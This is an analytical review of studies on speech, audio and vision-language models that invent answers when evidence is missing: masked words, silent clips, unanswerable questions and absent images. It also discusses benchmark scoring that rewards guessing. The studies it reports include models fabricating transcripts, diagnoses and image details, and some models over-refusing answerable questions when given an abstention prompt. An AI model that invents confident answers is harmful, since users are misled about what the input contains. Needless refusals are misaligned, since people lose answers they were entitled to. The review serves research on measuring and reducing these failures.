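The MMAR result depends heavily on the chance level used. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts chance at 29.3%, presumably because some questions have fewer than four options. At that level, the share of above-chance accuracy that the models keep falls from 29% to 18%. The prior still helps on all three benchmarks, but it accounts for less than half of the models' above-chance accuracy.

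Some questions give away the answer, such as one in MMAU that asks for the source of "the moo sound". Questions about speech are harder to answer without listening. With no audio input, average accuracy on MMAU was 39.5% for speech and about 47% for both music and other sounds.

The models behind these averages differ widely. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% with audio and 60.9% without, so it kept 72% of its advantage over chance. DeSTA2.5-Audio fell from 65.2% to 28.1% and kept only 8%. A weaker prior did not consistently go with better repair. DeSTA2.5-Audio had the best EAR of the open models on the masked recordings, but Audio Flamingo 3 had a higher R than Qwen2.5-Omni on both datasets, even though Qwen2.5-Omni kept only 48% of its advantage without audio. There are too few models in both studies to say more.

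A low score can also mean that a model declined to answer, since a reply that picks no option counts as wrong. The text model behind Voxtral-Mini, another of the eight, scored 20.0% on MMAU-Pro. That is well below chance, which would be surprising if it had picked an option every time. No-input accuracy therefore depends on both how readily a model guesses and how good its guesses are.

Much of the prior comes from the text model, and training on audio can add a good deal more. Foo and colleagues also tested the text models underlying the eight systems. The text models averaged 37.4% on MMAU, 12.4 points above chance, and the finished systems averaged 44.6% without audio. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni have the same text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 45.5% by itself. After audio training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7% without audio and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9%. Audio Flamingo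 3 may have gained more because its training questions resembled those in the benchmark, but Foo and colleagues don't trace the cause.

These figures show that answers given without evidence are often marked correct on the tests researchers use to compare these models. They don't prove that a model ignores the audio when it has some, since it might use the moo and reach the same answer. The benchmarks also offer a short list of options, which makes a blind guess much more likely to succeed than in an open question about someone's favorite city.

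### Is a fragment of the recording enough?

Foo and colleagues also report that only 3.0 to 4.2% of the questions a model answered correctly with audio but not without it needed the complete clip. A fragment was enough for the rest. If this is right, most answers depend on a short stretch of sound, much as the answer in the Boston recording depends on one word.

Foo and colleagues' result of 96 to 97% is less informative than it looks. They cut each recording into two, three, four and five equal pieces, asked the question again with each piece alone, and counted a fragment as sufficient if the model was right on at least one piece. With four options, a blind guesser succeeds at least once in n tries with probability 1 − 0.75^n, which is 76% for the five smallest pieces and 98% for all fourteen. The researchers don't specify which pieces count. If all fourteen do, blind guessing could produce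 their result.

This calculation assumes that each guess is independent, which exaggerates the role of luck. A model that gets nothing from a fragment will tend to repeat the choice it made without audio, and for these questions that choice was wrong by definition. The share of questions that a fragment can settle could therefore be high, but we can't tell how high from a count of "at least one success".

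Average accuracy over the pieces doesn't have this problem. For the speech questions in MMAU, the models averaged 67.2% with the full recording, 57.5% with half of it and 39.5% with none. Half a recording preserved (57.5 − 39.5) / (67.2 − 39.5), or 65%, of what the audio contributed. We would expect 50% if the evidence always lay entirely in one half, because the other half would be useless, and 100% if either half were always enough. The figure is 66% and 67% for the speech questions in the other two benchmarks, and 93% for music in MMAU. Almost any part of a song is enough to answer a question about its genre, but the answer to a question about speech is more often in one place, and without that part of the recording the model has little except its prior to rely on.

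### Why silence is an imperfect control

Some researchers replace the audio with silence instead of removing it. He and colleagues gave five models 30 seconds of silence in place of each recording. The average accuracy was 49.8% on a 1,000-question version of MMAU, 36.6% on MMAR and 37.8% on MMSU, a benchmark of perception and reasoning questions about speech. Chance on these was 25.5, 29.3 and 25.0%. (The MMAR average includes a score of 46.5% for one model, Kimi-Audio, which appears as 40.5% elsewhere in the same work. With the lower score, the average would be 35.4%.)

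On MMAU, the two models that both studies tested were about as accurate with silence as with no audio. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.5% with silence and 48.7% with no audio, and Qwen2-Audio scored 38.8% and 38.3%. On MMAR, Qwen2.5-Omni did worse with silence than with no audio (32.4% against 41.3%), while Qwen2-Audio did better (33.1% against 26.0%). The two studies scored replies differently, which may account for part of these gaps.

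*When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) shows directly that silence changes what models write. The paper tested models on written problems that need no audio, with and without five seconds of added silence. On grade-school arithmetic, the small version of Qwen2.5-Omni got 79.15% right in both cases, but about 10% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in equal numbers. Across the two models and two benchmarks for which the paper gives exact figures, silence flipped between 9 and 16% of answers, while accuracy fell by less than 3 points. In further tests, longer silences flipped more answers and lowered accuracy further.

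Silent audio is therefore a tolerable control for measuring a benchmark average, but a poor one for telling whether a model needed the audio to answer a particular question. It also differs from a missing file, because a recording of 30 silent seconds is evidence that nobody spoke, and a model could legitimately use that evidence.

### Attention to text in hallucinated transcripts

The studies above compare inputs with outputs. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the inside of a speech recogniser built on a language model. To compute each new token, such a model combines information from all the earlier tokens, giving each a weight. This weighting is called attention. In this recogniser, the earlier tokens include the audio and the words written so far, so the weights give some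 idea of how much each new word draws on either.

The researchers define a hallucinated word as a kind of insertion, a fabricated word that corresponds to nothing in the correct transcript. For other words, text tokens got more attention in the model's early layers, and the share going to audio tokens grew in the later ones. For hallucinated words, almost all the attention went to text in every layer.

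Attention weights alone don't show what caused a word to appear, so Yan and colleagues also disabled parts of the model by setting their output to zero. They measured how much this changed the probability of each hallucinated word. Disabling the attention modules changed it more than disabling the feed-forward modules, the other main component of each layer.

This test is weaker than it sounds. It measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a module that suppressed the hallucinated word would score as high as one that promoted it. In the basic design, information can move between tokens only through attention, so disabling it would presumably ruin correct words as well. The researchers don't report a comparison with correct words.

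Their redesign of the recogniser provides better evidence. They added layers that attend only to the audio, along with a filter that uses the timing of the speech, and insertions fell from 3.69% to 0.74%. With the filter alone, the rate was still 3.50%, so making the model attend to the audio apparently did reduce the number of words it made up.

(Yan and colleagues also report a separate hallucination rate, which fell from 52.01% to 8.69%. These numbers can't follow from their definition, which counts hallucinated words as a subset of insertions and divides them by the length of the correct transcript. If the measure is at least consistent between models, hallucination increased with the size of the language model, from 8.69% at 135 million parameters to 12.76% at 1.7 billion, while overall accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that larger models have stronger priors.)

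The recogniser in the main analysis is very small by current standards, with a language model of 135 million parameters and 100 hours of training speech, so the details may not carry over to large assistants. More importantly, the speech in this experiment was intact, and the model made little use of it. When noise has replaced "Boston", paying more attention to that stretch of audio can't recover the city's name. At most, it could reveal that something is missing.

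### Training data with an answer to every question

The prior may supply the name, but training strongly influences whether the model outputs a name or an admission that it couldn't hear one. A language model learns to produce the kinds of replies in its training examples, so if none of them declines to answer, the model will remain unlikely to decline.

For example, AudioMCQ, a training set that He and colleagues built, contains 571,118 multiple-choice questions about audio. A text model wrote them, mostly from captions of the recordings. Each question has one correct option and three wrong ones, so "I can't tell" is never the right answer.

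Many of the questions don't require listening either. He et al. gave three audio models the questions with silence in place of the recordings, and at least two of the three picked the correct option for 54.8% of them. Random guessing would produce this result for only 15.6% of questions (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³). Silence flips some answers, so this is a rough way to sort individual questions by whether they need the audio, but the gap is far too large to be noise. A model trained on these questions practices always answering, and it can be right on about half of them without using the sound. He et al. use the sorting to train models differently on the two groups, which is one of several possible remedies. One dataset can't represent all training data, but models trained on this one took first place in a 2025 audio question-answering competition.

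Training on text has a related effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. It shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fitted to that text should invent answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors. The proof covers facts from training, not gaps in a recording. But a city name masked by noise is a more extreme case of the same kind, because no amount of training text could reveal which city this particular speaker likes.

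Later stages of training often use human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which learns the same preference and scores replies automatically. A plausible invention can then score higher than an admission of ignorance. The problem could be worse for speech, since an annotator has to listen to the recording to discover that it doesn't support the confident answer.

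### Scoring that gives nothing for abstaining

Tests reward guessing as well. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because even a wild guess might earn a point. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains something invented. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

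The ten benchmarks mostly test text models, but the incentive to guess is just as strong for audio. Based on the averages from Foo and colleagues, a model that received no audio would score 44.6% on MMAU if it answered every question, and 0 if it truthfully replied that no recording had arrived.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

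p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is greater than 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence, p, exceeds t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that corresponds to t = 2/3.) The table applies the rule to the Boston recording, using the invented figure of 20% for Paris and assuming that a model is 90% sure of "Boston" when traffic noise only partly covers the word.

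| Recording | Best answer | Confidence | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise replaces "Boston" | Paris | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 | Abstain |
| Traffic runs under "Boston" | Boston | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

Without a penalty, answering is the better choice in both rows. With the penalty, the better choice differs between them, and a penalty smaller than 3 would have the same effect. At 20% confidence, any penalty above 0.25 points (0.2/0.8) makes abstaining better. Stronger priors require larger penalties. For the model that never received any audio on MMAU, answering every question would score better than abstaining until the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 0.8 points (0.446/0.554).

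The rule only works if a model's confidence is roughly accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and they note that this training can disrupt the match. Whether speech models have a usable measure of confidence when a word is missing has to be tested separately.

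The argument about scoring seems correct about incentives. It shows which strategy scores best under a given rule, but not how much that rule has shaped any particular model. It also can't explain why models differ so much. Developers of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni presumably face similar benchmarks, yet Gemini 2.5 repaired or declined on at least 63% of the masked WDYL recordings and Qwen2.5-Omni on at most 2%. Much of that difference must come from the models' training data or their ability to detect the gap in the recording.

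*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the scoring explanation beside a more pessimistic result by Xu and colleagues, who prove that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did simple arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know". Such a system would be useless for most purposes, so the reply doesn't show that a capable assistant could avoid inventing answers altogether. But Xu and colleagues' proof is about all possible inputs taken together, so it gives no reason to think that a model couldn't learn to report half a second of noise where a name should be.

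## Do models fail to hear the gap, or fail to judge what it means?

A model can answer "London" to the masked Boston recording for two reasons. It may not detect that a word is missing, because the language model processes the vectors for the noise like those for any other sound. Or it may detect the noise and name a city anyway, because it doesn't infer that the question can no longer be answered, or doesn't act on that inference. A better speech encoder might fix the failure to hear the gap but would do little for the failure to judge what it means.

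A cascade can separate these two failures because its text model works only from a written transcript. Given an accurate transcript, the text model should abstain correctly if the problem is hearing, but still invent answers if the problem is judgement.

Nesterenko and colleagues built their experiments around this comparison, but they interpret one of the outcomes differently. If the cascade abstains correctly where the speech language model does not, they attribute the failure to reasoning, because the information needed to abstain must have been in the recording. But this result shows only that a speech recogniser could extract the information, and the speech language model may have missed it. To attribute the failure to judgement, we also need evidence that the speech language model took in the recording about as well as the recogniser.

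### A clear result from synthesized speech

The first test used 40 passages from SQuAD, a standard collection of reading-comprehension questions, converted to audio with a text-to-speech system. The researchers prepared 100 questions: 30 whose answer is stated in the passage, 30 whose answer follows from it, and 40 that the passage doesn't answer. A language model wrote the last two groups, and annotators checked them.

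Qwen2-Audio and the cascade answered each question under two prompts. The plain prompt asked the system to listen and answer. The abstention instruction told it to use only information from the audio and to reply with a fixed sentence if the audio did not contain the information needed to answer.

The table gives the results in percent, along with those of a second test on human speech.

| Test | System | Prompt | Fabricated answers | Over-refusals | Stated answers correct |
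|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized speech, 100 questions | Qwen2-Audio | Plain | 92.5 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| | Qwen2-Audio | Abstention | 17.5 | 61.7 | 23.3 |
| | Cascade | Plain | 62.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | Cascade | Abstention | 2.5 | 6.7 | 93.3 |
| Human speech, 376 questions | Qwen2-Audio | Plain | 94.0 | 0.0 | 80.1 |
| | Qwen2-Audio | Abstention | 69.8 | 0.7 | 79.4 |
| | Cascade | Plain | 87.2 | 0.7 | 72.3 |
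| | Cascade | Abstention | 67.7 | 11.3 | 68.8 |

With the abstention instruction, Qwen2-Audio fabricated far fewer answers on synthesized speech, but it also refused 61.7% of the questions it should have answered. The cascade fabricated an answer to only one of the 40 unanswerable questions and rarely refused the answerable ones. From these results alone, the researchers would have attributed Qwen2-Audio's failure to reasoning.

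But Qwen2-Audio picked up much less from these recordings than the cascade did. With the plain prompt, it got a third of the stated answers right, while the cascade got all of them. Qwen2-Audio can only process the first 30 seconds of a recording, and the passages lasted 31 to 55 seconds. The researchers suspect that length caused the errors, although only one of the 24 answers they could locate in the transcripts came after the cut-off. Whatever the cause, this test can't rule out a failure of hearing.

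### The advantage disappears with human speech

The second test used recordings of 40 people reading SQuAD paragraphs aloud. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions meant to look answerable. The set has 141 answerable and 235 unanswerable questions. The researchers cut every recording to 30 seconds and kept an answerable question only if its answer was still audible.

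Once given the abstention instruction, the two systems fabricated answers at almost the same rate, and the cascade refused answerable questions more often. Its speech recogniser got some names wrong, writing "Ontario" for "Monterey" and "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq".

Both systems fabricated more answers on the second test, but only the cascade got worse at recognising unanswerable questions. A better measure of this ability than the fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which a system abstains minus the share of answerable ones it refuses. Random abstention would score about 0 and perfect performance 100. With the abstention instruction, the cascade fell from 90.8 (97.5 − 6.7) on the first test to 21.0 (32.3 − 11.3) on the second, while Qwen2-Audio rose slightly, from 20.8 (82.5 − 61.7) to 29.5 (30.2 − 0.7). Qwen2-Audio fabricated more answers on the second test because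 it abstained much less often on all questions, answerable or not.

This also qualifies Nesterenko and colleagues' conclusion that the instruction makes a system abstain more indiscriminately. That is roughly what Qwen2-Audio did on the first test. On human speech, however, the instruction was selective but too weak. It cut the model's fabricated answers by 24.2 percentage points and made it refuse only one of the 141 answerable questions.

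### The same questions over two recordings

The two tests differ in both the speech and the questions. To separate the effects of these differences, Nesterenko and colleagues took 26 of the paragraphs they had as both synthesized and human recordings, cut each recording to 30 seconds, and asked the same 214 questions about both versions, of which 88 are answerable and 126 are not.

This paired set shares its synthesized speech with the first test and its questions with the second, so the three can be compared. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions for which models made up an answer when given the abstention instruction.

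| System | Generated questions, synthesized speech | SQuAD 2.0 questions, synthesized speech | SQuAD 2.0 questions, human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.5 | 78.6 | 72.2 |
| Cascade | 2.5 | 11.1 | 65.9 |

Changing the questions, from the first column to the second, raises the fabrication rate by 61.1 points for Qwen2-Audio and 8.6 for the cascade. Changing only the speech, from the second column to the third, raises the cascade's rate by 54.8 points, while Qwen2-Audio's falls by about 6, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The cascade's increase could not be due to chance, since it fabricated an answer only with the human recording on 72 questions and only with the synthesized one on 3.

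With the plain prompt, the cascade also fabricated more answers on human speech (87.3% against 64.3%), and Qwen2-Audio again barely changed (92.9% against 92.1%).

The first step in the table is less informative than the second because it changes the passages and their length as well as the questions. Harder questions probably explain part of the 61.1 points. The automatic filter used to prepare the generated questions rejected unanswerable ones that reused words from the passage without introducing a new focus, and these may have been the hardest to recognise as unanswerable. But Qwen2-Audio also refused most of the answerable questions in the first test, whereas it correctly answered 87.5% of the answerable questions in the paired set on synthesized speech. Much of the increase must therefore reflect a greater general readiness to answer.

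The middle column best separates hearing from judgement. On these recordings, Qwen2-Audio and the cascade found the stated answers about equally well (87.5% and 86.4%), yet Qwen2-Audio fabricated about seven times as many answers. This evidence, which the first test lacked, suggests that the failure is one of judgement.

Nesterenko and colleagues withdraw their original conclusion, arguing that the cascade's lead only measured how much easier synthesized speech is to transcribe. The withdrawal seems to go too far. A cascade tests judgement best when its transcript is accurate. On human speech, the text model also had to cope with transcription errors, so its failure doesn't show that Qwen2-Audio's failure on clear speech was a hearing failure.

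A bigger problem is that the two systems use different text models. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination in audio models, lists the text model inside Qwen2-Audio as Qwen-7B. The cascade uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is newer and may be better at abstaining whether the input is text or audio. Comparing the cascade with Qwen2.5-Omni, which has the same text model, would be fairer.

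### What transcription errors do to a text model

Transcription errors hurt the cascade's abstentions far more than its answers. When human speech replaced synthesized speech in the paired set, the cascade gave 13 fewer correct answers out of 88, but 69 more fabricated ones out of 126. It isn't obvious why a worse transcript should lead to more fabricated answers, since garbled text might be expected to make a reader more cautious.

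One possible reason is that transcripts misspell names. To answer a question about Khanbaliq from a transcript that contains "Can Balik", the text model has to accept a near match. When asked about a place that the passage never mentions, it may then assume that the name is there but misspelled. This is speculation, because Nesterenko and colleagues give examples of the errors but no overall error rate.

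They also don't report how the text model performs when given the correct text of the human recordings, which would be easy to test because the original paragraphs exist. If the cascade's rate returned to about 11%, transcription errors would clearly be to blame. The researchers conclude that a better recogniser in front of a text model would not repair the failure, but their paired recordings suggest that it might help a great deal. The recogniser they used, Whisper-medium, is also smaller than Whisper-large-v3, the source of Qwen2-Audio's encoder.

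The exact rates may not apply to other systems. Both systems tested come from the Qwen family and have about 7 billion parameters, one text-to-speech system produced all the synthesized speech, and all the recordings are of English read from a text. The first test is small, so the cascade's 2.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 12.9%. The researchers tried only two prompts, which is too few to show how much a better-worded instruction could help.

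### An unstated answer leaves nothing to hear

The speech is complete in all of these recordings. A question is unanswerable because nobody said the answer, and no sound marks where it is missing. To notice this, a model has to take in everything that was said and compare it with the question.

A masked word is easier to notice because the noise is a clue and the sentence around it is incomplete, but harder to notice because the question still fits the recording. In the Boston recording, the second speaker did name a city, so a model that only checked whether the recording covers the topic would answer the question about the speaker's favorite city.

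The cascade results therefore may not apply to masked words. A cascade's response would depend largely on whether its recogniser left a gap in the transcript or filled it in, and none of the seven models in the one-word masking experiment was a cascade. Wider masks lead to more repair, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, that hearing matters for masked words.

### Questions that can be rejected without listening

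A model can reject some unanswerable questions from their wording alone, without hearing the audio. Kuan and Lee took multiple-choice questions about short recordings and made them unanswerable in three ways. They deleted the correct option, replaced the options with ones of the wrong kind (such as emotions for a question about an animal), or asked something that no sound could settle. The right choice in each case was "None of the above" or a similar option.

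An unanswerable question counted toward the score only if the model had answered the original version correctly. This rule excludes many cases in which the model couldn't identify the sound. The table gives the results for animal recordings, in percent.

| Model | Original question | Correct option deleted | Options of the wrong kind | Question no sound could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4 | 20.5 | 83.6 | 86.5 |
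| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1 | 51.0 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 55.3 | 82.0 | 64.6 |

Three of the four models did worst when the correct option was missing, the only one of the three question types that they could not reject from the text alone. Masked recordings resemble this type because the question looks normal and only the audio shows that something is wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni rejected more than four fifths of the questions whose fault was visible in the text, but repaired or declined on at most 2% of the masked WDYL recordings. The formats differ too much for a close comparison, but this model clearly has some ability to reject a question.

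The missing-option results are partly a failure of judgement, since a model that had just picked "dog" picked another animal once "dog" was removed. But imprecise hearing probably explains some of the errors, because picking "dog" from a list only requires the sound to be more like a dog than like the alternatives. For human sounds such as coughs, sneezes and throat clearing, GPT-4o-Audio scored only 29.4% with the correct option deleted and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.2%, both well below their results for animals. A model that can't confidently distinguish throat clearing from a cough has little basis for choosing "None of the above" when "cough" is on the list.

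Audio Flamingo 3, by contrast, almost never rejected a question about animals, even when no listening was necessary, so its failure can't be due to hearing. It also picked an option for every question about silent recordings.

(In their text, Kuan and Lee credit Audio Flamingo 3 with 99.1% on one set of questions that no sound could settle. Their table gives this score to its predecessor, Audio Flamingo 2, and 9.8% to Audio Flamingo 3.)

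Kuan and Lee also list results for reasoning versions of some models. With the correct animal deleted, Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 20.5 to 59.1% and Audio Flamingo 3 from 0.7 to 31.9%. Telling models to choose "None of the above" if no listed answer was right improved every model, though they don't give those figures. Neither change gives a model any more sound, so the gains suggest that part of the problem was how the models used the sound they had.

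Nesterenko and colleagues point out that this benchmark gives no direct evidence about invented speech. It contains no speech recordings of its own, and the "None of the above" option is a hint that the question may have no answer.

### Speech reported where there is none

A more direct test is to ask what a speaker says in a recording that contains no speech. The model only has to detect that nobody is talking, not compare a question with a long passage. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models "What does the speaker say in the recording?" for 192 such items. Ten scored below 9%, including GPT-4o-Audio at 6.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.1%.

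For one of these recordings, Qwen2-Audio reported the words "Kids are talking by the door", MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal reported "and subscribe for more videos!" The last two are stock phrases from the ends of online videos, so these models again seem to be falling back on their priors.

These scores are not fabrication rates. The researchers graded replies with a program that looks for keywords, and it may have missed some acceptable ones. When Soi and colleagues had people read 1,000 replies to *HalluAudio* questions, the readers found substantially less hallucination than the original scores indicated. The one high score, 99.9% for Llama-Omni2, is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues print an example in which this model replied that it had no access to the recording, and they list that reply as an error. If the model gave the same reply to most of the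 recordings, the program may have counted a generic refusal as correct.

A model's reply can fail to reflect what is audible. Asked about the recording without speech, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied, "She asked if I had seen the movie." Asked whether two voices overlapped in another recording, it replied that it had no access to audio files, although that recording did contain speech. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since "What does the speaker say" presupposes a speaker.

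In a small test reported in *MECAT*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to describe the speech in two clips classed as silent. Twelve models reported speech in at least one clip, and seven of those reported it in both. The smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni transcribed "I'm gonna be a daddy" from the first clip. Audio Flamingo 3 reported a man saying "Thank you" in the first clip and a woman saying it in the second.

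Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either clip. The newer Gemini 3 Flash described a man talking in the first and a man counting in Spanish in the second. Two clips are far too few to show that the newer model is worse, or to estimate how often any model invents speech. The clips also may not have been perfectly silent, since several models mentioned a rumble, a machine or a low tone.

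Five models reported speech in one clip but not the other, although the request was the same, so the sound must have affected what they wrote. Asking each model first whether anyone was speaking would help show whether it fails to hear the gap or fails to judge what it means. A model that answered "no" and then supplied a transcript on request would have failed to act on what it had detected.

### False premises about speech, sound and music

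The most recent evidence comes from questions with a false premise. Soi and colleagues tested ten models on 3,000 clips, split equally among speech, environmental sounds and music. They had a language model write four questions about each clip. Two contradict the audio, such as asking how many times a cat meows when the only sound is a doorbell. The other two ask for facts beyond the recording or contain false claims about the world, so they are less relevant to hearing.

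Another language model judged whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The researchers refined its instructions by comparing its verdicts with human labels for 1,000 replies. The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, of four of the models on the questions that contradict the audio.

| Model | Speech | Environmental sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5 | 62.6 | 73.6 |
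| Kimi-Audio | 30.9 | 71.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 37.2 | 50.6 | 56.8 |
| MiMo-Audio | 63.9 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

All ten models accepted or invented something in more than half of their replies about sounds and music. They did better on speech, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from August 2026, did far better. It can evidently reject a false premise when the recording has clear words to check it against, so a general inability to judge is unlikely to explain its much higher rate on music. Soi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that speech supplies explicit wording whereas music and other sounds have to be interpreted.

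Part of the difference could come from the scoring, because the judging model reads written descriptions of the clips instead of listening to them. For speech, the description is a transcript, which covers everything that was said. For music, it is often a caption, which may leave out an audible instrument, so a correct reply about that instrument could count as a hallucination. The questions also differ between the three kinds of audio, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of hearing.

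The 9.5% also isn't reassuring about masked words. A model with good speech recognition can find the evidence against a false premise because it is still in the recording. But when noise covers "Boston", no words in the recording contradict "London".

The remaining questions again show how much a model's rate of declining depends on what it is asked. Qwen2.5-Omni abstained on about three quarters of those about speech and sound clips, many of which are about obscure details such as which microphone someone used. The same model hardly ever declined to answer a question about someone's favorite city, possibly because that question is much more ordinary.

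### How far each explanation holds

Neither explanation is enough by itself, and "judgement" covers both recognising that an answer is missing and acting on this without being told to. The paired recordings separate the two for the cascade's text model. On synthesized speech, it fabricated answers to 64.3% of the unanswerable questions with the plain prompt and 11.1% with the abstention instruction. Both prompts were tested on the same recordings, so the difference can't be due to hearing. On about half of the unanswerable questions, the text model could recognise that there was no answer, but it gave one anyway unless the prompt told it how to decline. The instruction also lowered accuracy on the answerable questions from 94.3% to 86.4%.

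The same instruction did much less for Qwen2-Audio on these recordings, lowering its rate from 92.1% to 78.6%. An unwillingness to abstain without being asked can't explain the remaining 78.6%. Poor speech recognition is also an unlikely explanation, since Qwen2-Audio found the stated answers about as well as the cascade did. That leaves weaker judgement, either because its text model is older or because checking a question against audio is harder than checking it against text. Nesterenko and colleagues also found that Qwen2-Audio's internal state partly predicts which unanswerable questions it will answer, so its failure to abstain doesn't mean that this state contains no relevant information.

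Even a model that is good at judging when to abstain is limited by how well it hears the input. On human speech, the instruction reduced the cascade's rate only from 87.3% to 65.9%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely accepted false premises about speech but usually accepted them about music. Training a model to abstain more readily would therefore help only as far as its hearing allows, and improving only the encoder would still leave a model that answers by default.

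When words are masked, it is still unclear how much each failure contributes, because the best evidence on judgement comes from recordings with nothing masked. To help settle this, researchers could ask a model that answers "London" whether noise covered any of the words. They could also give it the transcript "[noise] is my favorite city" and repeat the original question. If the model reported the noise but still named a city from the transcript, the failure would be one of judgement. A better encoder would be the right place to start if the model missed the noise but declined to answer from the transcript, since that would be a failure of hearing.

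## Does the same thing happen when an image or a soundtrack is missing?

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in text, much as speech language models do with audio. Researchers have run tests on them that the masked-speech studies did not include, such as asking a model directly whether part of the input is there. Several of the tested models date from 2026. But the most detailed study removes the whole image, which is more like a recording failing to load than a single word being masked.

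### Questions about an image that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without sending any images. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to license plates, circuit diagrams and satellite views. The questions are all open-ended, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" When a question could pass for general knowledge, such as one about the phase of the moon, the researchers also told the model to answer based on the image. They gave no other instructions.

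The models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants) confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100%. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, although one might expect it to make a model check.

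GPT-5 judged the replies, including its own. It counted a reply as a mirage unless the reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. This rule correctly excludes guesses that are marked as guesses, but it would also count empty or off-topic replies as mirages, so the true rate could be somewhat lower.

The sample replies leave little doubt that models often do invent answers when the image is missing. Gemini 3 Pro gave a license plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and reported exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asked to name a celestial object, three models answered Mars, Saturn and the Moon, each with supporting details such as rings or a polar ice cap. This looks much like the answers of Paris and London for the recording with Boston masked. Each model gives an answer of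 the right kind, but the answers differ between models.

A missing image should be easier to detect than a masked word, because the language model normally receives no vectors when no image is attached. The models did detect missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through developer APIs, which suggests that the apps have extra safeguards. But when the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the message, the apps produced mirages about as often as the APIs. Software that loses a file but still lists it as attached could accidentally have the same effect.

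### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro, again without giving it an image, to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image (a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide), 200 times each. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

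The prompt pushed the model in this direction by claiming that there was one attachment, referring to "my" mole or scan, and asking for a final diagnosis. People who show a mole to a doctor usually have a reason to worry about it, and medical teaching material contains far more disease than a random sample of the population would. We would therefore expect roughly this lean toward disease from a model that answers from its prior.

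Models can also invent normal findings. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. A false alarm usually leads to another examination, which may reveal the mistake, but a patient who gets a false all-clear may not seek one.

### Benchmark scores without images

The researchers ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The prompts for most of the benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer, so this experiment measures how well models guess when they aren't supposed to decline to answer.

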